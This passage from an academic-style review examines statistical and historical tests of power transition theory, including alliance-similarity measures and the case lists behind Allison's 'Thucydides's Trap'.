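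Houweling and Siccama called their design "rather primitive". An overtaking in 1874 followed by a war in 1877 would count as a peaceful overtaking in one period and a war without an overtaking in the next. An overtaking in the same period as a war might also have come after the war, or resulted from it. The test therefore cannot settle whether challengers attack before or after they catch up, a dispute that DiCicco and Levy thought very damaging to Organski's school. Houweling and Siccama also did not measure dissatisfaction, which other researchers usually score by comparing alliance portfolios. They knew of no study of what leaders had said about their country's position during an overtaking.

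Doran offered a rival explanation. He thought that war becomes likely at "critical points", when a state's share of world power changes direction or its rise or fall starts to speed up or slow down, because leaders then have to revise their expectations. Houweling and Siccama (1991), in *Power Transitions and Critical Points as Predictors of Great Power War*, agreed that an overtaking does not raise the risk of war unless at least one of the two states is also passing through a critical point. When both conditions held, war always followed. This would explain why half of all overtakings are peaceful. However, Doran had changed the dates of several critical points in later publications, and Houweling and Siccama showed that the changes strengthened the association with war. Because the rule rests on so few cases and on adjusted dates, it needs testing on cases that were not used to develop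 it.

### Changing the measure of power

Houweling and Siccama had changed the method, the measure of power and the list of great powers all at once, so nobody could tell which change had produced their stronger result. De Soysa, Oneal and Park (1997), in *Testing Power-Transition Theory Using Alternative Measures of National Capabilities*, repeated the analysis with both CINC and GDP and with different lists of great powers. They found substantial support for power transition theory, but the strength of that support depended on the measure they used and the states they included.

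The groups are so small that redating a few overtakings can change the result substantially. Among the strongest states, Houweling and Siccama found war in eight of 17 overtakings (47 per cent) and in three of 19 other cases (16 per cent), a gap of 31 percentage points. If using a different measure of power moved just two of the eight overtakings that ended in war into another period, those two pairs would count as wars without an overtaking. The rates would then be six in 15 (40 per cent) and five in 21 (24 per cent), about half the original gap. Such changes are likely, since dates based on GDP and CINC can differ by decades for the same overtaking. Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino doubt that many of the supposed overtakings happened at all.

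The finding still has some value. If it were pure accident, a change of measure would be as likely to reverse it as to weaken it, and de Soysa and colleagues still found support for the theory. But because the strength of the result depends on the measure, nobody should attach a precise figure to the danger.

### Counting allies before 1815

Comparing states only in pairs, without counting their allies, can distort the evidence in either direction. Suppose one state has 30 units of power and three neighbours have 15 each. If the neighbours ally, they outweigh the strong state by 45 to 30. If the strong state then holds back, a researcher who looks only at pairs will record three unequal pairs at peace, which seems to support Organski, even though the alliance kept the peace. If the strong state attacks and fights all three, the researcher will record three wars between unequal states, which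 looks like evidence for balance-of-power theory, even though the alliance failed to deter the attack.

Kim dealt with part of this problem by comparing coalitions from 1648 to 1815, a period Organski had left out as pre-industrial. He built an index from each state's share of soldiers, population and naval strength, and judged which other states would support it by how closely their alliances matched its own. A state could therefore count as an ally without having signed a treaty. He found that war was most likely when the challenger and its allies had caught up with the dominant state.

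In one of his calculations, the probability of war rises from 0.62 to 0.96 as the weaker side goes from 15 per cent of the stronger side's power to equality. The figure of 0.62 is far too high to be a realistic risk for such an unequal contest, because the calculation leaves out everything else in the model. The change in the odds (the chance of war divided by the chance of peace) is more informative. The odds rise about fourteenfold, which would take a risk of 2 per cent for the unequal sides to about 23 per cent at equality.

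Kim's finding is the most direct statistical evidence against the claim that balanced coalitions keep the peace, and it comes from the period that balance-of-power writers most associate with their theory. There is good reason for caution, though, because Kim left out Austria, Prussia, Sweden and the Ottoman Empire, for which he had no naval data. Austria was one of the main balancers in Europe and fought in coalitions against both Louis XIV and Napoleon.

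The other reason is that governments form alliances when they see a war coming. If Europe's rulers combined against Louis XIV because he was already bent on expansion, the two sides would be nearly equal when war broke out, but the equality would be a response to the danger, as balance-of-power theorists expect. To show that equality itself raised the risk of war, a researcher would need to compare equally aggressive states, some facing a coalition of equal strength and some not.

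Kim also admitted that his pairs were not independent. Ten of them come from 1800 to 1815 alone, and he treated his significance tests only as a rough guide to the strength of each association. The results also depend on which wars are counted. Kim counted the Seven Years' War as a major war by Organski and Kugler's criteria because it killed about 124,000 soldiers a year in battle, more than the War of the Spanish Succession, but Gilpin did not include it among his hegemonic wars.

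### Concentration across the whole system

J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey studied all the great powers together instead of comparing pairs of states. In *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War* (1972), they tested whether war was more common between 1820 and 1965 when power was spread evenly. An even spread went with less war in the nineteenth century, as balance-of-power theory predicts, and with more war in the twentieth, as its rivals would predict. The difference may reflect a real change in world politics, or the two world wars may dominate the twentieth-century figures.

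To combine the two levels, Houweling and Siccama suggested that overtakings start wars between pairs of states, and that these wars spread when power is widely dispersed, because no state is strong enough to stop them. In 1875 Britain and Russia warned Bismarck not to attack France again, and he did not, but in July 1914 Britain waited. By Doran and Parsons's figures, Britain's share of great-power capabilities was lower in 1914 and in 1939 than at any earlier time since 1816.

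The suggestion fits hegemonic stability theory fairly well, but the evidence consists of only two wars and one crisis. Britain's share of power also does not fully explain its hesitation in 1914. British ministers feared that promising to fight would embolden France and Russia, and that promising to stay out would embolden Germany. The warning of 1875 came from two great powers acting together against a third, so a balance-of-power theorist could count it as support for that theory.

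### Every pair of states

Because there are so few great powers, some researchers have tested the theory on all states. Sobek and Wells (2013) argue in *Dangerous Liaisons* that Organski's reasoning applies to any two states, since it concerns how a leader and a rising challenger deal with each other. They examined every pair of states from 1816 to 2001 and found that overtakings raised the risk of a militarized dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The effect did not depend on whether either state was powerful or whether the two had different preferences.

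The larger sample makes chance a less likely explanation. But the result gives Organski's school only ambiguous support. If overtaking is just as risky between weak states with similar preferences, its danger may have little to do with dissatisfaction or a contest for leadership, and may instead come from a more general cause, such as the commitment problem. Most militarized disputes also end far short of war, so their causes may differ from those of great-power wars.

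*The Balance of Power and War*, which covers 1816 to 2014, illustrates how little the distribution of power explains in samples this broad. In its worked example, when a state's strength relative to another doubles, its odds of starting a confrontation rise by about 6 per cent. A shared border or a narrow sea crossing multiplies those odds by about 23.

In this example, directed and undirected data favour opposite theories. Stronger states start more confrontations, yet unequal pairs have fewer overall. The textbook's author does not know why, but the two findings are compatible. Suppose that equal pairs have four confrontations per thousand years, with each side starting two, and that unequal pairs have three, with the stronger side starting 2.5 and the weaker 0.5. A state then starts more confrontations as its advantage grows, from 0.5 when weaker to 2 when equal and 2.5 when stronger,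 but equal pairs still have more in total. Strong states may be more aggressive towards weak ones, as balance-of-power theorists fear, and weak states may give way or avoid provoking them, as Organski thought. Neither finding measures the effect of overtaking, because the example compares levels of power in a given year.

*Unfair fights*, a study of how states respond when rivals pursue nuclear weapons, found that the risk of preventive conflict was greatest when a preponderant state faced a rival that was rising but still weak in conventional arms. Challengers near parity were not especially likely to be attacked. The bargaining models can explain this, because a much stronger state can strike with more certainty of success and fewer losses. But the study concerns sudden shifts from a new weapon, so it is less informative about two large economies growing at different speeds, where tests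 of speed are more relevant.

### Whether parity is a cause at all

Douglas Gibler questioned the usual reading of these results in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* (2017). He argued that neighbours that became states at about the same time and in similar conditions tend to have similar power. They may also have inherited unsettled borders. If so, parity and conflict could occur together because both result from when and how the states developed.

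An invented example shows how this could mislead a researcher. Among 100 pairs of neighbours that formed together and still dispute their borders, 60 are equal in power and 40 are unequal. One pair in ten fights, whatever the distribution of power. Among another 100 pairs with settled borders, 20 are equal and 80 are unequal, and one in 50 fights, again whatever the distribution of power. Across all 200 pairs, 8 per cent of the equal ones fight, against fewer than 5 per cent of the unequal ones. Equality appears to raise the risk of war by more than two-thirds, although it has no effect in either group.

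A researcher can reduce this problem by comparing pairs of states with similar histories and borders, and any broad study that has not done so is open to Gibler's objection. The objection applies less well to the wars that most interested Organski, such as those between Britain and Germany, which shared no border in Europe and industrialised decades apart. Gibler's argument also concerns levels of power more than changes in them, so it does not explain why Houweling and Siccama found a higher rate of war among pairs in which one state overtook the other than among pairs that stayed equal.

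## Measuring whether a rising state is dissatisfied

Organski expected war only when a challenger was both strong and dissatisfied, so a test that records only power leaves out half of his theory. A fair test also needs evidence of dissatisfaction from before any war, including for challengers that stayed at peace. Houweling and Siccama found 17 overtakings among the strongest states, eight of which coincided with war. If a historian afterwards called the challengers that fought dissatisfied and the others satisfied, the theory would fit all 17 cases, and it would fit them equally well however many wars there had been.

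Such evidence is scarce because dissatisfaction exists in the minds of a country's leaders. Kim and Morrow's formal model represents it as a single number, the value a rising state places on the status quo, but governments do not report this value. In a master's thesis on the problem, Houtsma (2022) lists eight works that describe the poor understanding of satisfaction as one of the theory's main weaknesses. Members of Organski's own school, including Kugler, Lemke and Tammen, wrote several of them.

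### Comparing alliance portfolios

Many researchers measure dissatisfaction using alliances, because historians have recorded them back to 1816 and earlier. A state's alliance portfolio is the list of its commitments to all other states. Two portfolios are similar if the states have made the same commitments to the same partners. Researchers take the dominant state's portfolio to represent the order it leads, and call a rising state dissatisfied if its portfolio is very different. They usually score a defence pact as 3, a neutrality or non-aggression pact as 2, an entente (little more than a promise to consult) as 1, and no alliance as 0.

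In 1975 the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita proposed comparing portfolios with Kendall's tau-b, a measure of how far two rankings agree, and Woosang Kim later used it in his tests of power transition theory. To calculate it for states A and B, a researcher takes every possible pair of partners. The pair is concordant if A and B both have the stronger commitment to the same partner, and discordant if A favours one and B the other. A state "ranks" a pair if its commitments to the two partners differ. Then

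tau-b = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / √(pairs A ranks × pairs B ranks).

A tau-b score of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. Suppose A and B each have five potential partners. A has defence pacts with the first two, and B has one with the third, so A's portfolio is (3, 3, 0, 0, 0) and B's is (0, 0, 3, 0, 0). Six pairs of partners have different values in A's portfolio, and four do in B's. Two pairs are ranked in opposite orders (the first partner against the third, and the second against the third) and none in the same order, so tau-b is −2/√24, or −0.41.

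Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter objected in 1999 that rankings ignore how strong a commitment is. If a state C had only ententes with A's two allies, its portfolio would be (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and tau-b between A and C would be a perfect 1, although A has promised to fight for these partners and C only to talk to them. Signorino and Ritter proposed a score based on the differences themselves:

S = 1 − 2 × (sum of differences / largest possible sum).

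A and B differ by 3 on each of three partners, for a total of 9 out of a possible 15, so S is −0.20. For A and C the total is 4, so S is 0.47.

S became the standard measure, but it has a serious flaw. Suppose we add twenty distant states to the example, none of them allied with A or B. The sum of differences is still 9, but the largest possible sum is now 75, so S jumps to 0.76. A and B share no allies, but they now appear closely aligned because neither has an alliance with any of the twenty added states. Tau-b stays negative, though it changes to −0.06 because A and B now rank many more pairs.

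The same thing happens with real countries. Häge (2011), in *Choice or Circumstance*, calculated S for Britain and the other permanent members of the United Nations Security Council from 1950 to 1990. Britain's score with the Soviet Union was about as high as its score with the United States, and its score with China was higher than both throughout. A researcher using S would therefore have had trouble identifying the Soviet Union as a dissatisfied state during the Cold War.

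### Correcting for chance

Häge's remedy starts from the fact that most states have few allies, so any two portfolios will share many blanks. He compares the differences between two portfolios with those that chance would produce:

corrected score = 1 − (observed share of differences / share expected by chance).

He recommends recording only whether an alliance exists, because he doubts that the types of pledge form a scale. In the five-partner example, A is allied with 40 per cent of the partners and B with 20 per cent. If each had picked its allies at random, they would be expected to differ on 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 44 per cent, of the partners. They actually differ on 60 per cent, so the score is 1 − 0.60/0.44, or −0.36. This version is called Cohen's kappa. The other version, Scott's pi, assumes that both states are equally inclined to form alliances, so it uses their average of 30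 per cent for both.

| Measure | Five partners | With twenty more states, allied with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Tau-b | −0.41 | −0.06 |
| S | −0.20 | 0.76 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.36 | −0.06 |
| Scott's pi | −0.43 | −0.06 |

The extra states still affect kappa and pi, which is reasonable. When there are only five possible partners, A and B must have made some effort to avoid each other's allies. When there are 25, two states with three alliances in total would usually share no allies even if they chose partners at random. Their portfolios are then weak evidence of how the two governments feel, so a score near zero is appropriate. Some countries form many more alliances than others for reasons unrelated to their choice of partner. Luxembourg, for example, could do little to defend Bolivia, whatever it thought of the world order. Häge therefore prefers kappa for alliances.

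Signorino and Ritter instead proposed giving powerful partners more weight. Miller (2026), in *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity*, reworks their example of Germany and Russia in 1914. Across 20 European states, tau-b is 0.03 and S is 0.40, an odd score for two countries about to fight each other. Weighting each partner by its CINC score lowers S to −0.46. That looks much more sensible, but Miller points out that weighting would also make the similarity of Israel and Jordan in 1950 depend far more on their relations with India than on those with Egypt. Weighting is also awkward in a test of Organski's theory, because a shift in power would change the measure of dissatisfaction even if no government had changed its mind.

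Kappa does not solve the problem with the German case. Calculated from the same figures, it is about 0.06, so the two portfolios were no more different than chance would make them. Germany had a defence pact with Italy and Russia had an entente with it, and kappa counts these ties as agreement. If we leave out the Russian entente, kappa falls to −0.21. The verdict on two of the most important states in the history of the subject therefore depends partly on how a researcher codes Russia's weak entente with Italy.

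### What tests with these scores found

Kim (2002), in *Power Parity, Alliance, Dissatisfaction, and Wars in East Asia, 1860-1993*, tested the theory in a region that Organski had not used to build it. Counting allies' support as in his earlier work, Kim found that war was most likely when a dissatisfied challenger came close to the dominant state's strength, as Organski predicted. One weakness is that Kim's method can use the same alliances to measure both a state's satisfaction and the support it can expect. In his study of Europe before 1815, he used the similarity of alliance portfolios to estimate which states would help which. If similarity also measures satisfaction, a misleading treaty distorts the measures of both motive and opportunity, and the two will seem more closely related than they are.

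Dissatisfaction also seems to matter when there is no parity. *The Paradox of Power Asymmetry* (2017) asks why weak states challenge the United States. Weaker states whose alliance portfolios differed from the hegemon's were more likely to start militarized disputes, and dissatisfied ones were more likely to challenge the hegemon when it was fighting a war elsewhere. The result supports Organski's claim that dissatisfaction motivates challenges, but not his claim that the opportunity comes from the challenger's own growth, since these states had an opening because the hegemon was distracted. However, a weak state may risk a dispute with no hope of replacing the hegemon.

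These results could change with a different score. Häge reran Erik Gartzke's study of why rich countries with open financial markets rarely fight. The data covered about 158,000 observations of pairs of states after 1945, with similarity measured by votes in the United Nations. When Häge used S, states with more similar votes were more likely to go to war with each other. By his estimate, a rise of 0.5 in S multiplied the odds of war by about five and a half. The effect disappeared when he used kappa. The choice of score also changed whether democracy appeared to matter. In the supplement to his article, Häge repeated two other studies of conflict, with alliance data instead of votes, and again found that conclusions could depend on the measure.

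Pairs with unequal power fought less often under every similarity score used in the Gartzke study. The evidence that parity is dangerous therefore does not depend on a particular measure of similarity, although the evidence that dissatisfaction makes it more dangerous often does. Häge's published dataset, *Chance-Corrected Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity (FPSIM Version 2) Data*, contains kappa and pi scores based on alliances from 1816 to 2012, so repeating the older power transition tests would take little work. Kappa may not be the final choice of measure, since Lee (2024), in *Concept and measurement*, has re-examined the assumptions behind S and tau-b and proposed further alternatives.

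### Arms build-ups

Lemke and Werner (1996), in *Power parity, commitment to change, and war*, measured dissatisfaction by military spending instead of treaties. They reasoned that a challenger committed to changing the order will arm unusually fast, and that a dominant state committed to keeping it will do the same in reply. They therefore compared how far each state's military growth exceeded its normal rate. Suppose a challenger's military budget normally grows by 3 per cent a year and now grows by 12, while the leader's normally grows by 2 and now grows by 5. The challenger's growth rate has risen by 9 percentage points and the leader's by 3, so on this reasoning the challenger is the more determined of the two.

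Lemke and Werner studied contenders among the major powers and a group of minor powers, each in its own local hierarchy. They found that war was significantly more likely when the two sides were at parity and the challenger's extraordinary build-up exceeded the dominant state's. In *Regions of War and Peace* (2002), Lemke looked for the same pattern in Africa, the Far East, the Middle East and South America. Parity and dissatisfaction were associated with war across these regions, although the added risk varied in size.

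As a measure of dissatisfaction, a military build-up has two advantages over an alliance. It costs a lot of money, so a government is less likely to undertake it as a courtesy, and it can change within a year or two. But using it comes close to inferring dissatisfaction from the war itself, because a government that has decided to fight will buy weapons first, whatever its reason for fighting. A frightened government will buy them too, because of the security dilemma, and Houtsma adds that domestic pressures may drive the spending instead. When researchers measure power by CINC, a build-up also brings the challenger closer to parity at the same time as it makes the challenger count as dissatisfied. Military spending makes up a sixth of the index, so a challenger that raises its share of world military spending by 12 percentage points raises its CINC score by two points.

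Efraim Benmelech and Joao Monteiro's *Military Spending and War* (2025) compares defence spending with armed conflict across many countries over 75 years. Increases in spending had no effect on the risk of conflict in the short run and reduced it slightly in the long run. If build-ups usually revealed an intention to overturn the order, we would expect conflict to follow them more often. But Lemke and Werner's claim is only about a challenger at parity that is arming faster than its leader, and an average over all countries could easily hide such cases.

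### Votes, borders, governments and access

Votes in the United Nations General Assembly are plentiful, and they concern questions that governments disagree about. But a vote commits a government to little, since it can vote against the United States and still trade with it. Voting records also begin only in 1946, after both world wars, and leave out resolutions adopted without a vote. *Consensus decisions and similarity measures in international organisations* shows that this omission makes the usual similarity scores misleading. Suppose that two states disagree about 15 of every 100 resolutions each year. If the Assembly votes on 20 of the 100, including those 15, the two states agree in 25 per cent of votes. If it votes on 60, again including those 15, they agree in 75 per cent and seem to have grown closer, although they still disagree about the same number of resolutions.

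A territorial claim is more direct evidence, because a state that wants land back dislikes something about the present arrangement. But a government can want one province and still value the trading rules, the currency system and its seat on the Security Council. Gibler's argument about borders applies here too. If unsettled borders cause wars by themselves, a study that counts them as dissatisfaction will overstate the support for Organski's theory.

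Another approach compares forms of government. Lemke and William Reed argued in 1996 that democracies have tended to be satisfied because the dominant states of the past two centuries, Britain and the United States, built an order that suited countries like themselves. The measure is easy to apply, and it predates the wars it is supposed to explain. But it cannot distinguish this argument from the simpler one that democracies seldom fight each other for reasons unrelated to the international order. It also changes too slowly to show why a dictatorship that accepted the order for thirty years would turn against it.

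Organski defined dissatisfaction as a belief that the order gives a state less than it is due, so one way to measure it is by how open the order is to the rising state. If a state produces 20 per cent of the members' combined output but has 8 per cent of the votes in a lending institution, the gap is 12 percentage points. Researchers could calculate similar gaps for access to markets, seats on councils or, before 1914, colonies. Such gaps seem closer to the theory than any alliance score, but leaders decide which ones to resent. For most of his career, Bismarck cared little that Germany had no colonies, while his successors cared a great deal.

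Gill-Tiney (2023), in *Rising Powers, Subordinate Monopolization, and Major Interstate War*, argues that war becomes more likely when a rising state tries to shut other major powers out of a weaker country, and less likely when it lets them trade and pursue their interests there. In 1901, for example, the Japanese statesman Itō Hirobumi proposed to Russia that Japan control Korea and Russia dominate Manchuria. Russia would not accept Japanese bases on the Korean coast, and the two countries were at war within three years. Gill-Tiney tested his theory on the disputes of 13 rising powers between 1816 and 2010, and found more consistent support for it than for explanations based on relative power, status or domestic politics. If he is right, how a rising state treats its smaller neighbours is a better warning of war than its view of the international order as a whole. With 13 rising powers,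 though, a few cases could account for much of the result.

All these measures treat dissatisfaction as one thing, and most studies divide states into the satisfied and the dissatisfied. Houtsma separates political from economic dissatisfaction and expects the political kind to be more dangerous. In his account of the interwar years, the United States was unhappy with the economic order but content with the political one, while Germany objected to both. The distinction is useful, but he applied it to two countries whose later history he already knew.

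### Alliances as a sign of fear

The main objection to alliance scores, which Miller presses hard, is that a treaty may reflect a government's fear of its neighbour rather than its opinion of the international order. In ATOP, a large dataset of alliance treaties, only about 35 per cent of alliances include a promise to defend the partner, while 56 per cent include a promise not to attack the partner, which governments seldom need from a friend. The usual scale counts the German-Soviet non-aggression pact of August 1939 as two-thirds of a full alliance, yet Germany invaded the Soviet Union 22 months later.

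Russia's treaties give a rough way to test the objection. If alliances reflected a state's view of the international order, Russia's should have had something to do with Britain, the dominant state, whereas if they reflected fear, they should have involved countries that could reach Russia with an army. Of the 12 Russian alliances that Miller lists as in force between 1850 and 1899, five included Austria-Hungary, three more were with Prussia or Germany alone, three were with France and one was with China. None was with Britain. The French alliance of the 1890s was a defence against Germany, and the earlier treaties with Austria-Hungary and Germany were partly meant to manage quarrels among the three. Russia is only one country, but it has signed the most alliances, and its choices fit fear of neighbours much better than a view of the order.

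These measures also work less well when the dominant state has few formal allies, as Britain did for much of the nineteenth century. Suppose that a dominant state has none in a system with 40 possible partners. A rising state that also has none gets an S of 1, while one with three defence pacts gets 0.85, so S depends only on the rising state's alliances. Kappa is zero if the rising state has any allies and cannot be calculated if it has none. Tau-b cannot be calculated in either case, because the dominant state's ties to every partner are the same. The United States, which avoided alliances before 1914, would look perfectly satisfied on S. It may well have been satisfied, but any other country without alliances would get the same score.

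Defenders of alliance scores can point out that if the scores were only noise, Kim should have found no link between them and war, because random errors usually hide a relationship rather than create one. But fear of neighbours can create one, because a state surrounded by enemies is likely both to have unusual alliances and to end up in a war, even if no state cares about the international order. To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare rising states that faced similar threats from their neighbours but had different relations with the leader.

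Even an alliance with the dominant state can be misleading evidence of satisfaction. Britain and Japan became allies in January 1902, after Itō's talks in St Petersburg failed. An alliance score would class Japan as a satisfied power, yet it attacked Russia two years later. Organski's followers can say that Japan had no quarrel with Britain's global order and was fighting over a regional one. If so, Japan's alliance portfolio should not have been compared with Britain's, and the researcher must decide which state led East Asia in 1904 before measuring Japan's satisfaction.

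### A dissatisfied dominant state

Organski assumed that the dominant state is satisfied, and the standard measures build in this assumption. When researchers measure satisfaction by similarity to the dominant state's portfolio, that state always gets a perfect score because its portfolio is being compared with itself. Lemke and Werner interpret an unusual build-up by the challenger as commitment to change, but the same build-up by the dominant state as commitment to the status quo. Neither measure could identify a dominant state that wanted to overturn the order.

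Yet leading states sometimes turn against their own rules. In 1971 the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold, which ended a central part of the monetary system it had designed in 1944. From 2017 it blocked new appointments to the appeals body of the World Trade Organization, so the body could no longer hear cases after December 2019. Rivals can copy the leader and catch up through open trade, as Gilpin argues, so an order can come to favour a rising state more than its founder. The founder may then want different rules in order to keep its rank.

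Organski's followers could answer that dissatisfaction with some of the rules is not dissatisfaction with the hierarchy, which a state at the top has no wish to overturn. The distinction is fair, but it has to apply to challengers too. A rising state that wants more votes in a lending institution but has no desire to lead the world should then also count as satisfied. To treat both sides alike, researchers could record which state first broke or blocked the existing rules, and when. If the leader usually moved first, some of the resentment scholars measured in challengers would be a response to the leader's attempt to hold them back.

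## Historical lists of rising and ruling powers

Historians who read a government's letters can learn about grievances that alliance scores miss, so some scholars have searched histories for rivalries between rising and leading states and counted how many ended in war. The best-known list comes from Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former American defence official who wrote *Destined for War* (2017). He uses "Thucydides's Trap" to mean the danger when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from his research centre, the Belfer Center, describes 16 such rivalries over five centuries and counts 12 that ended in war. Wan (2026), in *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?*, calls Allison's idea the dominant framework for understanding the rivalry between the United States and China.

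### Sixteen rivalries

Allison's team looked for every case since about 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. They searched well-known histories and works of political science, including Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics*, and followed *The New Cambridge Modern History* where historians disagreed. They counted a case as a war if fighting killed at least 1,000 people a year. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* acknowledges that scholars have no agreed measure of national power. The team set no numerical threshold for how far or how fast a state had to rise. A state could count as a "ruling" power in one region, or in one domain such as control of the seas.

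This last rule admits many more candidates than Organski's single pyramid does. The Habsburg dynasty, which ruled Austria, Spain and the Low Countries, appears as a rising power against France in the early sixteenth century. It also appears as the ruling power against the Ottoman Empire, whose army besieged Vienna in 1529, decades before the Habsburg struggle with France ended. In the mid-seventeenth century the Dutch count as the ruling power in trade and England as the rising one, although according to the case file itself, Dutch dominance survived the wars between them.

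Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, questions the most recent case, in which Germany has displaced Britain and France, both its allies, in Europe since the 1990s without a war. He asks why, if this case counts, the list leaves out the American takeover of France's role in Indochina, which also caused no war between those two countries.

Hanania also points out that the project's website listed 14 further candidates, only seven of which ended in war. Adding them would give 19 wars in 30 cases, or 63 per cent instead of 75. If war and peace were equally likely, the chance of at least 12 wars in 16 cases would be about 0.04, and the chance of at least 19 in 30 would be about 0.10. The comparison is a little unfair to Allison, because his team looked beyond the major powers in the project's second phase. But without a definition of how large a shift in power must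 be to count, a reader cannot check which candidates belonged in the first list.

The Belfer Center says it sought "the entire universe of cases" to avoid the usual problem of a biased sample. If its list is complete, other researchers who apply the same rule should find the same cases.

### The same books, a longer list

Students and faculty at New York University (NYU) tried to replicate Harvard's work in a study last updated in September 2025. They used the same variables, method and literature but found 21 cases instead of 16. This difference is probably their most useful result, because it shows how much applying the selection rule depends on the reader's judgment. The NYU team complained that Harvard had never defined "rising" and "ruling" in a measurable way.

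The team then removed three rivalries that it considered mainly dynastic or religious, because it saw little resemblance between them and relations between the United States and China. Of the remaining 18 cases, 12 ended in war, or 67 per cent. By NYU's calculation, the same exclusion removes two wars from Harvard's list and leaves 10 wars in 14 cases, or 71 per cent. The figures are close, but both teams relied on the same histories, so both lists would reflect any tendency of historians to notice the rivalries that ended badly. It is also hard to see why a quarrel over a crown should be excluded for being unlike the present when a seventeenth-century war over the spice trade is not.

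The NYU team put more weight on the absence of wars in either list from the most recent period, which they call the post-Westphalian or rules-based order. They infer that a conflict between the United States and China would probably involve economic pressure or cyber operations and, at worst, a proxy war. But each list has only two cases from this period. If every case had a two-thirds chance of war, both would still end peacefully about one time in nine.

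Hanania's larger set provides better evidence that the rate of war has changed. One of its seven cases since the middle of the twentieth century led to war. If the rate had stayed at 63 per cent and the cases were independent, the chance of one war or none would be about 1 per cent. Something probably changed after 1945, but the count cannot show whether it was nuclear weapons, greater wealth, better intelligence or all of these.

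### One rivalry under several rules

In 1519 King Charles of Spain, the head of the Habsburg dynasty, won election as Holy Roman emperor. Francis I of France had also wanted the title and feared that Habsburg lands would surround his kingdom. He encouraged his allies to invade Charles's territories, and Charles's army captured him at Pavia in 1525. The two dynasties fought on and off until 1559.

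Harvard's team treats France as the ruling power, the Habsburgs as the rising one and their forty years of fighting as one war. NYU's team classifies the French-Habsburg rivalry as an imperial succession that ended in war, and left it out of its final percentage. Its case notes describe four bouts of fighting, in 1521–29, 1536–38, 1542–44 and 1551–59, which another researcher might count as separate wars. Organski's theory excludes the rivalry because it came before industrialisation, and Lebow's data begin only in 1648.

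| Rule | Treatment of France and the Habsburgs | Harvard's total if only this case changes |
|---|---|---|
| Historians describe a rising and a ruling power | One war | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Leave out dynastic and religious rivalries | Excluded | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Begin in 1648, or with industrialisation | Excluded | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Count each bout of fighting | Four wars | 15 of 19 (79%) |

One entry does not move the percentage far, but researchers make similar choices about every entry, usually knowing how the story ended.

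The case can also serve as a strong example for balance-of-power theory. NYU's notes quote Paul Kennedy on the "imbalance in force" between France and the Habsburg territories, which suggests that the Habsburgs were already stronger. If so, France was a weaker state trying to check a preponderant one. After Pavia, Francis formed a coalition that included the pope and the Ottoman sultan.

Steve Chan makes the related objection in *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* that Allison does not separate states that rose through foreign expansion from those that grew at home. Charles inherited most of his lands, and Sweden, another rising power on the list, seized much of the Baltic coast in wars with Russia and Poland. Neighbours may have feared the conquests rather than the growth.

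### Power as output times population

In *Lost in transition*, Lebow and Valentino (2009) concluded nearly the opposite of what Allison did. They found that power transitions are very rare, mostly peaceful, and more often the result of wars than the cause. They also found that uneven economic growth seldom produces transitions, contrary to Organski and Gilpin, and that no state has been able to run the international system for long at the other major powers' expense.

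The list in Lebow's *The Past and Future of War* (2010) differs from others largely because it measures power by multiplying a country's GDP by its population. For empires, it counts only adjoining territories, so Britain's total excludes India. Spain led after 1648, Russia passed it in the early 1700s, the United States passed Russia in 1895, and China passed the United States in the 1980s. None of these three changes led to war between the two states involved. Britain and Germany never rank first, so by this measure neither world war resulted from Germany overtaking a leading Britain.

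Since GDP is population times output per head, this measure counts population twice. Suppose one country has 100 million people who each produce 1 unit, and another has 50 million who each produce 3. The second has the larger economy, by 150 million units to 100 million, but the first scores a third higher. Lebow replies that GDP and population rose and fell together among the great powers, most of which lived by farming until 1900. This defence is fair for 1700 but weak for the industrial period, when Britain and Germany were much more productive than Russia.

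The measure's rankings also differ from what people thought at the time. Lebow reports that most observers regarded France as the leading power until 1815, then Britain, and later Britain and Germany together. He thinks perceptions matter more than material power when states form alliances or compete for status. If so, overtakings that hardly anybody noticed, such as China's in the 1980s, are weak evidence about whether leaders fight when they see a rival catching up. They are stronger evidence against Organski, whose theory rests on material growth.

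Lebow and Valentino's claim that wars cause transitions is harder to dismiss. According to the Belfer Center, Sweden tripled its army between 1590 and 1630 and emerged from the Thirty Years' War as the strongest country in northern Europe. Allison counts this as a rise that led to war, but much of the rise came from earlier wars, and much of the rest came from the Thirty Years' War itself.

### Standing, fear and miscalculation

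Lebow also used histories and documents to try to establish who started some 94 wars between 1648 and the early 2000s, and why. Each war involved at least one great, rising or dominant power. Some attackers had several motives, so he recorded 107 motives in total. Standing, meaning a state's rank relative to others, accounts for 58 per cent of these motives, security for 18 per cent, revenge for 10 per cent and material interest for 7 per cent. He classed the rest as "other".

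This is awkward for Copeland and the bargaining theorists, who make fear of future weakness a main cause of war. It fits Organski's idea of dissatisfaction better, since a state may feel it has less rank than it is due. But Lebow thinks rising powers want the leading states to accept them, so they prove themselves by defeating weak or declining countries instead of attacking those states.

Lebow assigned the motives himself while testing his own theory that people fight for honour and esteem. He took some precautions. For example, he attributed the First World War equally to security and standing, although he thought standing mattered more. He put Hitler's wars against Western Europe, the Balkans and Russia under "other", whereas a follower of Copeland would have put at least the Russian war under security. He also concedes that looking only at attackers understates fear, which is a stronger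 motive for the states they attack.

Lebow counts only two wars between rising and dominant powers, the war of France and England against Spain after 1648 and the war in Korea in 1950. The count is low partly because he calls a state "rising" only until others accept it as a great power, and recognises no dominant power between 1815 and 1917. He classes Germany as a great power from 1871 and Britain as a great power but not a dominant one, so the war of 1914 does not qualify. The count must also leave out wars in which a rising and a dominant power fought each other after a dispute between other states had spread. Lebow classes France as dominant from 1659 to 1815. It fought Austria during the reign of Louis XIV and Prussia in the Seven Years' War, at times when he classes each opponent as rising.

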